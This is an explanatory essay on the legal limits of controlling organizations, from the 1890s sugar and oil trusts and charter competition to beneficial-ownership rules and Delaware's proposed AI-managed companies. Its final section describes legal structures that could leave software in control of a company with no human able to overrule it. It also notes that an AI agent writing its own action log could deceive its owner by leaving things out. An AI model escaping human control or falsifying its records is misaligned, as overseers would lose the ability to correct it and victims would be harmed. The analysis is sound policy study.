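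Most bans concern small businesses that have already failed. The Insolvency Service recorded 1,044 bans for misconduct at insolvent or dissolved companies, 773 of which involved abuse of Covid-19 support, such as government-backed loans. It also obtained 125 compensation orders and undertakings worth £4.5 million, an average of about £36,000 each. A ban stops a dishonest business owner or charity founder from openly starting again, but it is less useful against a large company, where the board can replace a banned executive with someone on the same bonus plan.

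### A person with something to lose

Personal penalties can succeed where fines on a company fail, because a manager usually gains much less from an offense than the company does. Dumping solvents saved the waste hauler $2 million, but suppose it earned the operations manager only a $50,000 bonus. If the manager has a 5% chance of going to prison and would give up more than $1 million to avoid prison, the bonus is not worth the risk. The company's lack of assets makes no difference. But if the manager faces only damages that an insurer will pay, the manager risks almost nothing.

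The calculation assumes that the decision was made, or could have been stopped, by a human who fears losing money or going to prison. To charge someone as a participant, prosecutors need a person who acted. Liability under *Caremark* depends on whether directors knowingly neglected their duty, and under *Park* on whether an officer had the power to prevent the offense. These rules could still work in a company that leaves its daily decisions to software, as long as a director could intervene. If nobody could, everyone named on the company's papers could plead *Park*'s defense of powerlessness, unless a court decided that giving up control was itself the wrong.

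## Relocation, restructuring and hidden ownership

In the early 1890s, New York won a court order dissolving a member of the Sugar Trust, and Ohio won one requiring Standard Oil to leave the trust that controlled it. Both monopolies reorganized under New Jersey law and continued operating. These cases remain the best historical test of whether a state can control an organization that can reincorporate elsewhere.

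A trust of this kind let many companies act as one. Most states did not allow a corporation to own another's shares, so the shareholders of competing companies handed their shares to a single board of trustees. In return, they received certificates entitling them to part of the combined profits. The trustees voted all the shares, chose every company's directors and decided how much each company would produce.

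### The Sugar Trust

The Sugar Trust began in 1887 and put at least 17 refining companies under a board of eleven. One of them was the North River Sugar Refining Company of New York. Its shareholders sold all their stock to John Searles, an officer of another member company, for $325,000. The board then took the stock in exchange for certificates with a face value of $700,000. On the board's orders, North River stopped refining sugar, which reduced the supply.

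New York's attorney general sued to dissolve North River. A court declared its charter forfeited in January 1889, and *American Trade Trusts*, a newspaper report from that month, says the press agreed that the ruling was a death blow to the trusts. North River appealed, arguing that its shareholders had merely sold their own property and that the corporation itself had done nothing.

In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.* (1890), Judge Francis Finch of the New York Court of Appeals wrote that when all of a corporation's shareholders and officers act together to change what it does, the corporation has acted. North River had surrendered its independence to an outside board and abandoned the duties that came with its charter. Finch accepted that one very rich person could lawfully have bought every refinery. But he reasoned that a state only tolerates what people do with their own money,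 while it would be responsible for a giant combination of corporations it had created.

The judgment dissolved a company that had already shut its plant. Finch declined to decide whether a sugar monopoly was illegal, and noted that New York law let manufacturers merge into a single corporation. The trust's organizers did so in New Jersey, forming the American Sugar Refining Company in 1891. The next year it bought four Philadelphia refiners that had produced about a third of the country's sugar. This gave it roughly 98% of American refining, a larger share than the trust had held. The federal government sued under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, but in *United States v. Knight Co.* (1895) the Supreme Court held that the act did not apply to manufacturing, so the purchases stood.

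### Standard Oil

The Standard Oil Trust began in 1882. Its nine trustees, including John D. Rockefeller, held 34,993 of the 35,000 shares in the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, and the company's directors held the other seven. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, learned of the arrangement in 1889 and sued. The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter from Ida Tarbell's history of the company, recounts that the businessman and political organizer Marcus Hanna and others urged Watson to drop the case.

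In March 1892, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled for the state in *State v. Standard Oil Co.* but left the company's charter in place. It held that the trust aimed at a monopoly and that an Ohio corporation could not let outsiders in New York run it for their own benefit. The state had missed Ohio's five-year statutory deadline for seeking forfeiture of the charter, and the court refused to make an exception even though officials had not known about the trust agreement. The court could only take away the company's power to take part in the trust, so the company could no longer recognize the trustees as shareholders, pay them dividends or let them vote.

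The trustees announced that the trust would dissolve. Tarbell called the dissolution "apparent", because Rockefeller and his associates still owned most of the shares in the separate companies and ran them together. In 1899 they made the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey the parent of the group. It raised its capital stock from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged the new shares for those of the other companies. New Jersey had made such holding companies lawful, so the owners no longer needed a trust.

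Other states tried to act against companies they had not chartered. Texas cancelled the business permit of Waters-Pierce, a Missouri oil company in the Standard group, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in 1900. Waters-Pierce dissolved, reorganized in Missouri under the same name and obtained a new Texas permit after its president swore that it had no tie to the trust. Investigators later discovered that Standard still owned most of Waters-Pierce's stock. Texas sued again, and in 1909 the Supreme Court upheld penalties of more than $1.6 million and a second expulsion. Hidden ownership had given the company several more years of business in Texas.

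In 1902, Minnesota tried to sue Northern Securities, a New Jersey company that J. P. Morgan and James J. Hill had formed to hold two competing railroads. The Supreme Court refused to take the case (*Minnesota v. Northern Securities Co.*, 1902) because the railroads themselves had to be parties, and adding them would have put the case outside its jurisdiction. The federal government then sued Northern Securities and won in 1904.

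### The federal break-up

The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906 and won in *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.* (1911). The defendants were the New Jersey parent, 33 other corporations, Rockefeller and several of his partners. The Supreme Court upheld an order that the parent give up its subsidiaries by distributing their shares to its own shareholders. The order also barred the defendants from rebuilding the combination in another form.

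Federal law succeeded where state law had failed because it made the combination itself illegal, whatever its legal form and whichever states had chartered its parts. One court could bind all the companies and the people who controlled them. Ohio could give orders to only one company, and New Jersey, which could have dissolved the parent, was earning fees from it. The federal courts did not need to revoke the parent's charter, so Standard Oil of New Jersey kept it and later became Exxon.

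The break-up only partly succeeded. Rockefeller and the other shareholders received stock in every successor company, so the same people at first owned businesses that were supposed to compete. Standard's share of American refining had also fallen from about 90% to below 70% before the decision, largely because rivals had developed new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere. These fields, as well as the Court's decision, therefore contributed to the growth of competition after 1911. The case is better evidence that a government can stop an organization from evading its orders than that those orders will quickly change an industry's behavior.

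### How a company changes its home state

New Jersey could shelter Standard Oil partly because of the internal affairs doctrine. Under this rule, the law of the chartering state governs relations among a corporation's directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the business operates. The doctrine also prevents Montana's new election law from taking limited liability away from the shareholders of a Delaware company.

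The rule determined whether a 2005 merger could go ahead. California law gave preferred shareholders a separate vote on mergers, even in some companies chartered elsewhere. VantagePoint, an investment firm that owned most of the preferred stock in Examen, a California-based software company, wanted to use that vote to block Examen's sale. But Examen was chartered in Delaware, where the law let all shareholders vote together. Delaware's Supreme Court applied Delaware law, and the merger went ahead.

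The doctrine is practical, because if every state where a company had shareholders could set its voting rules, the company might have to count the same vote in several inconsistent ways. But the doctrine also lets managers choose the rules that govern them by choosing where to incorporate.

A corporation can easily change its state of incorporation. A Delaware corporation, for example, can become a Texas one without dissolving. Its directors approve a conversion, the holders of a majority of its stock vote for it, and the company files papers in both states. Until 2022, Delaware required a unanimous stockholder vote. The converted company is the same legal person, with the same property, contracts, debts and pending lawsuits, and it does not have to move its offices.

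Conversion weakens charter revocation because generally only the chartering state can dissolve a corporation. A Delaware corporation that expects the state's attorney general to sue can become a Nevada corporation first. Delaware could still pursue it for debts and wrongs that arose before the move, but would presumably have no charter left to revoke.

### Competition for charters

States have a reason to welcome such companies because they pay fees and taxes. New Jersey earned so much from incorporations around 1900 that it could pay off its debt. In 1913 its governor, Woodrow Wilson, persuaded the legislature to ban most holding companies. Companies turned to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's permissive law in 1899. New Jersey soon repealed much of Wilson's reform, but it never regained its lead. This is a discouraging precedent for legislators in chartering states, because New Jersey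 lost the revenue and the holding companies continued elsewhere.

Justice Louis Brandeis described the competition among states for incorporations in 1933 as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the modern version of the charge in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that managers usually decide where to incorporate, so a state that wants fees will write laws that favor managers over shareholders. He called this a race for the bottom and wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies.

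Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a federal judge, replied in 1977 that investors consider a state's corporate law when they value shares. If Nevada let managers loot companies, investors would pay less for shares in Nevada companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money and would become cheap takeover targets, and the new owners could fire the managers. States would therefore compete to offer laws that shareholders value, in a race to the top. Roberta Romano of Yale supported this view in *Law as a Product* (1985) with evidence that the share prices of companies that changed states tended to rise around the time of the move. She also argued that Delaware's dependence on fees reassures companies, because the state has more to lose than others if its law becomes erratic.

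Later studies have not settled the matter. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian reported in 2004 that in data from 1991 to 2002, only small companies showed this difference, and only until 1996. A rise in share price when a company changes states is also hard to interpret, because the move is often part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, that investors may like for other reasons.

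Both sides mainly ask whether the competition is good for shareholders. For a check on organizational misalignment, the effect on the public matters more, and Winter's argument is little help on that question. Suppose one state made it harder to sue directors over illegal pollution that raised a company's profits. Managers would like the rule, and shareholders might too. The share price could rise while people downstream became ill. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard argued similarly in 1992 that states competing for charters have no reason to protect people who do not help choose where a company incorporates. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, has since argued that because of this competition, states could not keep AI systems from running companies.

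### Departures from Delaware

The competition intensified after January 2024, when a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package worth about $56 billion for Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Musk responded by telling other founders to avoid Delaware. Tesla's shareholders voted that June to reincorporate the company in Texas. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay in December 2025, but Tesla was already a Texas corporation.

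Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas made it harder for small shareholders to sue. The shareholder who challenged Musk's pay in Delaware owned nine shares. Within days of Texas passing its 2025 law, Tesla set its ownership threshold for shareholder suits at 3%, the most the law allows. A 3% stake was then worth roughly $30 billion.

Dropbox and the games company Roblox moved to Nevada in 2025, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that November that it would leave for Texas. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved its main business to Nevada and encouraged the startups it funds to consider doing the same. The Delaware Supreme Court made such moves easier in February 2025. Shareholders of the travel website TripAdvisor had objected that a move to Nevada would protect its directors and controlling shareholder from lawsuits, but the court held that protection from hypothetical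 future suits was not enough to make the decision suspect.

Few companies have left Delaware compared with the number that remain. The state has more than two million registered businesses, including about two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. But a state that depends on fees may change its law long before most companies leave. Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which restricts shareholder suits, within weeks of reports that several large companies were thinking of moving.

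The moves do not clearly support either side of the academic debate. Winter could point out that shareholders voted for them. But at several of the companies, a founder or controlling shareholder held a large share of the votes, and they are the most likely to benefit from weaker rights to sue. The vote is better evidence when a company counts the other shareholders' votes separately, as Tesla did.

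### Leaving the debts behind

An organization can also escape by moving its business to a new company in the same state. Suppose the waste hauler from the earlier examples faces $20 million in damages. Its owner forms a second company, which buys the trucks for a tenth of their value and hires the same drivers. The first company then goes into liquidation with almost nothing to pay the victims. Regulators call the second company a phoenix company.

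The accounting firm PwC estimated for the Australian government in 2018 that this practice caused direct losses of between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in the 2015–16 financial year. Unpaid suppliers lost between A$1.16 billion and A$3.17 billion, and workers lost between A$31 million and A$298 million in wages and other entitlements. Unpaid taxes and the government's enforcement costs made up the remaining A$1.66 billion. The range is wide because PwC had to infer which failed companies had probably been part of a phoenix scheme, and an honest owner who starts again after a failure can look much the same in the records.

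Courts can respond in two main ways. Fraudulent-transfer law, which goes back to an English statute of 1571, lets creditors undo a transfer of property. In most American states they can do so if the company meant to put the property out of their reach, or if it received much less than the property was worth and was or became insolvent. The hauler's victims could rely on either ground, since the hauler sold its trucks for a tenth of their value. They would usually have to sue within four years of the transfer.

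Successor liability lets creditors sue the second company directly. Normally a company that buys another's assets does not take on its debts, because otherwise few companies would buy a factory from a struggling manufacturer. But a court can make an exception if the buyer agreed to take on the debts, if the sale was in effect a merger, if it was fraudulent, or if the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller. The hauler's second company would fit the mere continuation exception well, because it has the same owner, trucks and drivers as the first.

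Some courts go further for people injured by defective products. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man had fallen from a faulty ladder whose manufacturer had dissolved. An unrelated company had bought the factory and brand name and kept making the same ladders. California's Supreme Court held the buyer liable because the sale and dissolution had left the injured man nobody else to sue, and the buyer was profiting from the old company's reputation. Most states have rejected this rule, partly because it holds a buyer liable for products it never made.

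Large companies use more elaborate structures to avoid liabilities, though courts have sometimes held them liable anyway. The oil and chemical company Kerr-McGee had decades of pollution to clean up. In 2005 and 2006 it moved its valuable oil and gas business into a new company and left the old liabilities with a chemical business, which it spun off as Tronox. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. A judge ruled in 2013 that the transfer had been fraudulent, and Anadarko, which had bought the new Kerr-McGee, paid $5.15 billion to settle the case. The money went to cleanup funds and other creditors, but only about nine years after Kerr-McGee began the restructuring.

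In 2021, Johnson & Johnson faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder caused cancer. It used a Texas statute that lets a company divide into two and assign its debts to either one. The company that received the talc claims filed for bankruptcy two days later. Courts dismissed that case and a second one because the company was not in financial distress. In March 2025, a judge rejected a third attempt, which proposed to pay claimants about $9 billion over time. The filings still delayed most of the lawsuits for long periods, and some claimants died while waiting.

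Governments can also pursue people who move from one company to the next. For five years after a British company goes into insolvent liquidation, its recent directors may not run another business under the same or a similar name unless a court permits it or another exception applies. Breaking the rule is a crime and makes them personally liable for the new company's debts. Since 2021 the Insolvency Service has also been able to investigate directors of companies that dissolved without a formal insolvency, so directors can no longer avoid a ban by having the company struck off the register. Australia now gives every director a permanent identification number, which makes it easier to connect a new company to the people behind failed ones. These measures do little if the real controller appoints a relative or a paid stranger as director.

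### What moving does not escape

A new charter changes much less than one might expect from the political argument over Delaware. The internal affairs doctrine applies the chartering state's law only to relations inside the company, not to pollution, wages, taxes, fraud on customers or dangerous products. Whether Tesla is chartered in Delaware or Texas, if it sells a defective car in California, California law governs the sale, and the state can sue Tesla, fine it or suspend its license to sell cars there.

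A state with many customers can influence what companies do elsewhere. California banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise almost all the pork that Californians eat. The pork industry sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. That year, the Court also allowed Pennsylvania courts to hear a worker's suit against Norfolk Southern, then a Virginia railroad, over exposure to chemicals in Ohio and Virginia. The railroad had registered to do business in Pennsylvania, which state law treats as consent to such suits.

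The cryptocurrency exchange Binance began in China in 2017, soon moved to Japan and later claimed that it had no headquarters. American prosecutors still had leverage because Binance had many American customers and needed access to dollars. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to violations that included failing to prevent money laundering, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned as chief executive and served four months in prison.

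Binance wanted to keep a profitable market and its founder wanted to settle his case, so the example may not apply to an organization with less to lose. A fraudster who sells worthless investments online can keep the proceeds abroad and abandon each website when the authorities find it. A judgment from one American state is enforceable in the others, but a foreign court may refuse to enforce it, as an English court did with the judgment workers had won against Cape. In practice, a state's power over a company depends on what the company cannot easily take with it, such as a refinery, a skilled workforce or millions of local customers.

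### Knowing who is in control

All of these remedies require the authorities to know who is behind a company. Texas gave Waters-Pierce a new permit because it did not know that Standard still owned the stock. Many American states let people form a company without naming its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. These states may ask for the name of a director or manager, but that person can be an employee of a firm whose business is setting up companies.

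Congress tried to close this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. It required most small companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control. Investigators could search the database, which was not public. The act exempted 23 categories of company, including large companies and regulated businesses such as banks, mostly because other agencies already supervised them. Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN received about 15 million reports from American companies.

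The Treasury stopped enforcing the ownership-reporting rule against American companies in March 2025 and exempted them later that month. It announced in August 2026 that the exemption was permanent (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. An American can therefore hide ownership through a domestic or foreign shell company without being reported to FinCEN.

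The Treasury argues that the rule burdened millions of law-abiding owners and that dropping it does not endanger national security. The first point has some merit, because a shop with two owners had to file the same report as a money launderer's shell company and risked penalties if it forgot. FinCEN also did not check whether the information in the database was true, which was a serious weakness. But these are reasons for a simpler form and better checks as much as for a near-total exemption. *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, finds that the exemption covers more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report. State filings do not fill the gap because the people they name may not be the real owners. The GAO recommended that the Treasury find ways to address the risk, and the Treasury disagreed.

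International assessors reached a similar conclusion. In 2024 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering, raised the American rating for company ownership rules from "non compliant" to "largely compliant" (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). Its new evaluation, published on December 1, 2026, lowers that rating to "partially compliant". Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, reports that the evaluation also rates the effectiveness of American ownership transparency as low, the same rating FATF gave in 2016. FATF estimates that about 11,667 foreign companies a year will have to report, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover. The assessors accept that American investigators can identify owners in complex cases, but find that scattered information makes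 it hard to do so quickly or systematically.

On October 27, 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the reporting rule. Their main argument, set out in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), is that an agency may not use its exemption power to cancel nearly all of an act of Congress. According to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026), the Treasury replies that the act lets it exempt whole classes of companies. The states have a strong point about the scale of the exemption, but the court must decide whether the statute limits it.

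Delaware and Nevada are among the states that sued. Both could require the same information from anyone who forms a company there, so a critic might ask why they want the federal government to collect it. Competition for charters is probably part of the reason. A state that required disclosure on its own could lose business to one that did not, whereas a federal rule would apply in every state.

FinCEN also plans to delete the reports it has already collected about Americans, citing privacy and the risk of a data breach, and has asked the National Archives for permission. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Destruction* (2026) announced on November 30 that a bipartisan group of 19 attorneys general had objected to the destruction of about 15 million records. The Archives had not announced a decision by December 1, and the states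 suing the Treasury say the deletion is due by February 2027. A court could reinstate the reporting rule but could not restore deleted files. Companies would have to report again, and those that had since dissolved might never do so.

Britain has moved in the opposite direction and requires companies to name each "person with significant control" on a public register. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that this can be someone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or influences key decisions without formally owning anything. For years the registrar accepted these names without checking them, and some people registered companies under stolen or invented identities.

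Since November 18, 2025, directors and people with significant control have had to prove who they are. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their yearly statement by November 11, 2026, and another 11.4% were on a path toward compliance or enforcement. The first prosecutions ended in September with fines for three directors, according to Young (2026), in *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*.

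These checks make it harder to run a company under a false name, and they help officials enforce bans on directors. They are less useful against a real person who lends their name to someone else. A student paid £500 to become a director can pass the identity check honestly, and the register will then list a verified director who has never made a decision for the company.

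## Companies managed by AI

A company may list a student paid £500 as its director but take its instructions from a computer program, and the public register would not show the difference. Software can already do much of a manager's work. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent (a program that takes actions toward a goal, as well as answering questions) chooses the shop's stock, sets its prices and hires its employees.

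Some legal scholars think a program could already control a company without any human having the right to overrule it. Delaware officials have proposed a more cautious arrangement, in which an AI agent would manage a company, but another business would own the company and be able to shut the agent down.

### Software in control of an LLC

A Delaware corporation cannot appoint a program to its board, because state law requires every director to be a human being. An LLC does not need a board. Its members write an operating agreement that sets out who makes which decisions, and the law places few limits on what they can choose.

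Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that this freedom could let a program control a company. A founder forms an LLC as its only member, gives it money and a program, and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the program's output and forbids changes without the program's approval. Then the founder resigns. The company still exists, owns its money and has to follow the agreement, but it has no member who could overrule the program. It could rent servers, sell storage space and pay its bills, and a customer it cheated would sue the company. No court would have to treat the program as a person, because the company is the legal person and its agreement only refers to the program's output.

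The founder's resignation is the weakest step. Many states follow a model statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern concludes that the founder can waive the 90-day rule in advance, because the statute does not list it among the rules that an operating agreement may not change. Delaware law is stricter, dissolving an LLC when its last member leaves unless someone takes that member's place. A variation on Bayern's method tries to avoid the problem with two LLCs, each of which is the other's only member. Both then have a member, but no human owns either one, directly or indirectly.

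Matthew Scherer objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that judges would not read the statutes this way. Legislatures presumably allowed a period without members so that, for example, a dead owner's heirs could take over the business, not so that software could own itself. Bayern answered in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that judges normally apply LLC statutes as written, and that legislatures wrote them to give founders wide freedom. No court appears to have ruled on the question. Scherer's prediction seems more likely to be right when a company has harmed somebody, since the judge would be weighing an injured plaintiff against a company with no human owner.

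The dispute may matter less than it seems, because a founder can get nearly the same result without resigning. A founder who stays on as the only member and signs whatever the program recommends without reading it breaks no rule about membership. Unlike a founder who resigns, however, this person could still intervene, and a court could hold them responsible for not doing so.

### LoPucki's four reasons

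Lynn LoPucki, the law professor who doubted that states could keep AI systems from running companies, took Bayern's argument as a warning. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) predicts that companies without human controllers will do best in crime, where a manager who cannot go to prison has the greatest advantage over human competitors. A company would also give the software an identity under which it could trade and build up wealth without revealing that it was software.

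LoPucki gives four reasons why states could not prevent this. Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, so a state that barred it from controlling LLCs would leave many other types available. Companies can quickly switch to another state's law. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they charter, so they cannot identify the ones controlled by software. States also compete for incorporation fees, and a state that questioned every founder closely would lose business from human founders too.

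The third reason has become stronger since 2018 because the Treasury has exempted American companies from reporting their owners. The second is weaker than it looks, since a state could still punish a relocated company for what it did to customers in that state. LoPucki's argument is mainly about whether a state can forbid software from controlling a company.

Competition for charters may also work differently for AI-run companies. States usually compete for large, lasting businesses whose managers choose where to incorporate. An ownerless LLC that sells stolen card numbers would pay a small fee and, like the shell companies that Delaware has dissolved, damage the register's reputation. Delaware's proposed AI-run companies would each pay $1,000 a year in tax, so 20,000 of them would bring in only $20 million, about 1% of the more than $2 billion the state collects from companies. Honest founders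 might prefer a strict state, because its approval would reassure banks and customers.

This reply is convincing about Delaware but less so about a state or country with little reputation to lose, and LoPucki's argument requires only one such jurisdiction. Since 2021 Wyoming has allowed some LLCs to hand their management to blockchain software, which runs on a shared network of computers and carries out its rules automatically. Several other states have passed laws recognizing such businesses, according to Quinn.

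### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware's plan began with a joint resolution in 2025. Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) describes the resolution as a step toward a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which selected businesses are exempt from some regulations, and says the sandbox itself would need legislation. In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company out of an AI agent and a digital currency, and Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!"

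A committee then produced a 36-page draft bill, dated June 2, 2026. The draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of entity called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage its business "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and have any lawful purpose except banking.

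Each AIC would have exactly one member, which would own it and choose its agent. An AIC could not be the member of another AIC, and an AIC without a member would have to dissolve, even if its operating agreement said otherwise. These rules would close both of Bayern's routes, the member's resignation and the loop of two companies that own each other. They may leave a longer loop open, because an AIC could apparently own an ordinary LLC that owned the AIC. Officials could refuse to admit such an arrangement, but the text does not expressly forbid it.

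*Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 13, 2026) makes the public case for the plan. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work and leads the state's partnership with industry. They argue that AI agents will trade whether or not the law is ready, that a ban would fail, and that a legal identity would give victims an entity to sue and make the agent's conduct traceable. If the United States offers no suitable legal form, they expect the business to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

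The warning about offshore business is the weakest part of their case. As Binance found, a company that wants American customers and dollars cannot easily ignore American courts. An operator who prefers anonymity would also have little interest in a program that requires an application, a named contact and a registration number. The sandbox would mostly attract careful businesses, so a clean record after 30 months would be little evidence of how careless ones behave.

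### How an AIC would pay for harm

An AIC's member would have to give it enough cash at the start and keep it "adequately capitalized". The company would have to be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount set by the secretary of state, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. It could not pay profits to its member if the payment would take it below these limits.

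Suppose the minimum capital is $1 million and an AIC owes its suppliers $4 million. It needs more than $5 million in assets, including $1 million in cash. If its agent then sends a dangerous chemical to the wrong factory and causes $20 million of damage, the victims and suppliers together have claims of $24 million against little more than $5 million in assets, so they would receive about 21 cents on the dollar. The capital requirement improves on ordinary company law, where owners can start with almost nothing, but it fully protects creditors and victims only if the minimum reflects the harm the business could do.

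The member would be protected from claims that rest only on its control of the AIC, provided the company had adequate capital when the harm occurred. Otherwise, victims could argue that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or legal agent, but they would still have to prove it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a failure to capitalize the company as an exception to the shield, but under the text it only removes a defense.

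Two other exceptions would apply even to a well-funded AIC. The member would be liable if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, and the Delaware General Assembly draft defines "willful" to include someone who merely should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The member would also be liable if it let the company do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. That purpose would have to be reasonably detailed, which would bring back the narrow purpose clause that ordinary companies abandoned long ago. An outsider who dealt with an AIC acting outside its purpose could sue the member as well as the company. This is fairer to outsiders than the old ultra vires rule, under which Riche lost his contract.

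The draft may undo much of the shield by requiring the member to add money "as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, a duty creditors can enforce. Read literally, this duty would let victims of the chemical accident make the member pay the roughly $20 million the company would be short. But another provision protects the member from the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to decide which prevails. If the duty to add money prevailed, an AIC would protect its owner less than an ordinary LLC does, and few businesses would want one.

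Laws about fraud and intent often require a plaintiff to prove what a defendant knew or meant, which is difficult when a neural network made the decision. Under the draft, the law would presume that an AIC knew any fact its agent held or could derive from its training, and that the agent intended its actions and the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. These presumptions make it easier to win against the company, but they do not show that the member knew anything, so they may not help a victim who needs to reach the member's money.

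### Two layers of ownership

Only an entity organized in Delaware could apply to the sandbox, even though the definition of a member includes individuals. A person who wanted an AIC would first need a Delaware entity, such as an LLC, to own it. The AI would then run the AIC while humans controlled the company that owned it.

Under this arrangement, the upper company's human managers can replace the agent, change its training or dissolve the AIC, so they could hardly claim, as John Park might have, that they were powerless to prevent an offense. A prosecutor or regulator would also know where to find them.

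But the second layer further protects the humans from liability. If the chemical victims pierced the AIC's veil, they would reach an LLC whose only asset might be the AIC, and they would have to pierce its veil too. The draft partly guards against this by requiring applicants to prove that they have adequate capital themselves, but it does not clearly require them to keep it. The member would owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the member could sue in the AIC's name. Unless a court appointed a receiver, enforcing those duties would in practice require the member to sue itself.

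### Who could admit, watch and stop an AIC

A committee with ten voting members would decide which businesses could form an AIC. Its members would include the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the state's AI commission. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the secretary of state would appoint the other two members. The secretary and these six appointees would hold seven of the ten votes. The chief justice's seat is also awkward because disputes over AICs would go to the Court of Chancery, whose decisions the Supreme Court reviews.

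Applicants would have to describe the risks to the public, explain how they would end the test, and swear that they had the technical ability to shut down their agent. They could also request exemptions from specific Delaware rules, but the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection laws would apply in full. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide and could take 30 more, a short time to examine an AI system and the business it will run. Each test could last up to two years.

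Before dealing with a customer or supplier, the AIC would have to disclose that the test was temporary, when it would end, that its owner had a liability shield, that the state did not endorse it, and where to complain. A counterparty could then ask for a deposit or refuse the deal. The draft permits tests only with counterparties, which it defines as entities, excluding individuals. Under a literal reading, an AIC could sell to a hospital but not to a patient. That would spare consumers the risk of dealing directly with an AIC, but it would not help a passerby hurt by its delivery truck, who would have received no disclosure.

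The agent would have to record every action it took in a signed document, and the member would have to keep the records for two years after the test. Officials could inspect them on request. This log could make an AIC easier to investigate than a company run by humans, whose executives often settle matters in unrecorded conversations. However, the agent would write the log itself, and the draft does not require a separate system to check it. An agent that was deceiving its owner might also leave things out.

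The public would see much less. Records that participants submitted would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. The committee would not publish its report on the program until the last test ended, although it could issue other reports earlier. Some secrecy is reasonable, because businesses would otherwise hesitate to reveal how their agents work. Secrecy is harder to justify for complaints and investigation results, which competitors could not copy and future customers would want to know about.

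Officials could stop an AIC far more easily than they can revoke an ordinary charter. The secretary of state could suspend a participant at once, or revoke its place and order the AIC dissolved, on "reasonable grounds to believe" that it had broken the law or was about to. The secretary could also do so if an action was "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". The participant could appeal to the committee but not to a court. The attorney general, the secretary or a creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for lacking capital, acting unlawfully or exceeding its purpose.

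This speed would be useful against a company that can sign contracts at any hour. But it also removes the protection that judges gave the NRA's members, so a hostile official could close an unpopular business without having to prove anything to a judge. This objection is weaker than it would be for an existing organization, because each participant would have chosen a temporary program with these terms. It would become serious if Delaware made AICs permanent and kept the same powers. Patibanda-Sanchez would like to add the form to the state's regular law if the tests go well.

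### Congress objects

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer on October 26, 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer fears the shield would let owners and investors escape liability for harm their AI does. Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting state action on AI. According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), he also suspects that hidden interests may want such state programs to keep out competitors.

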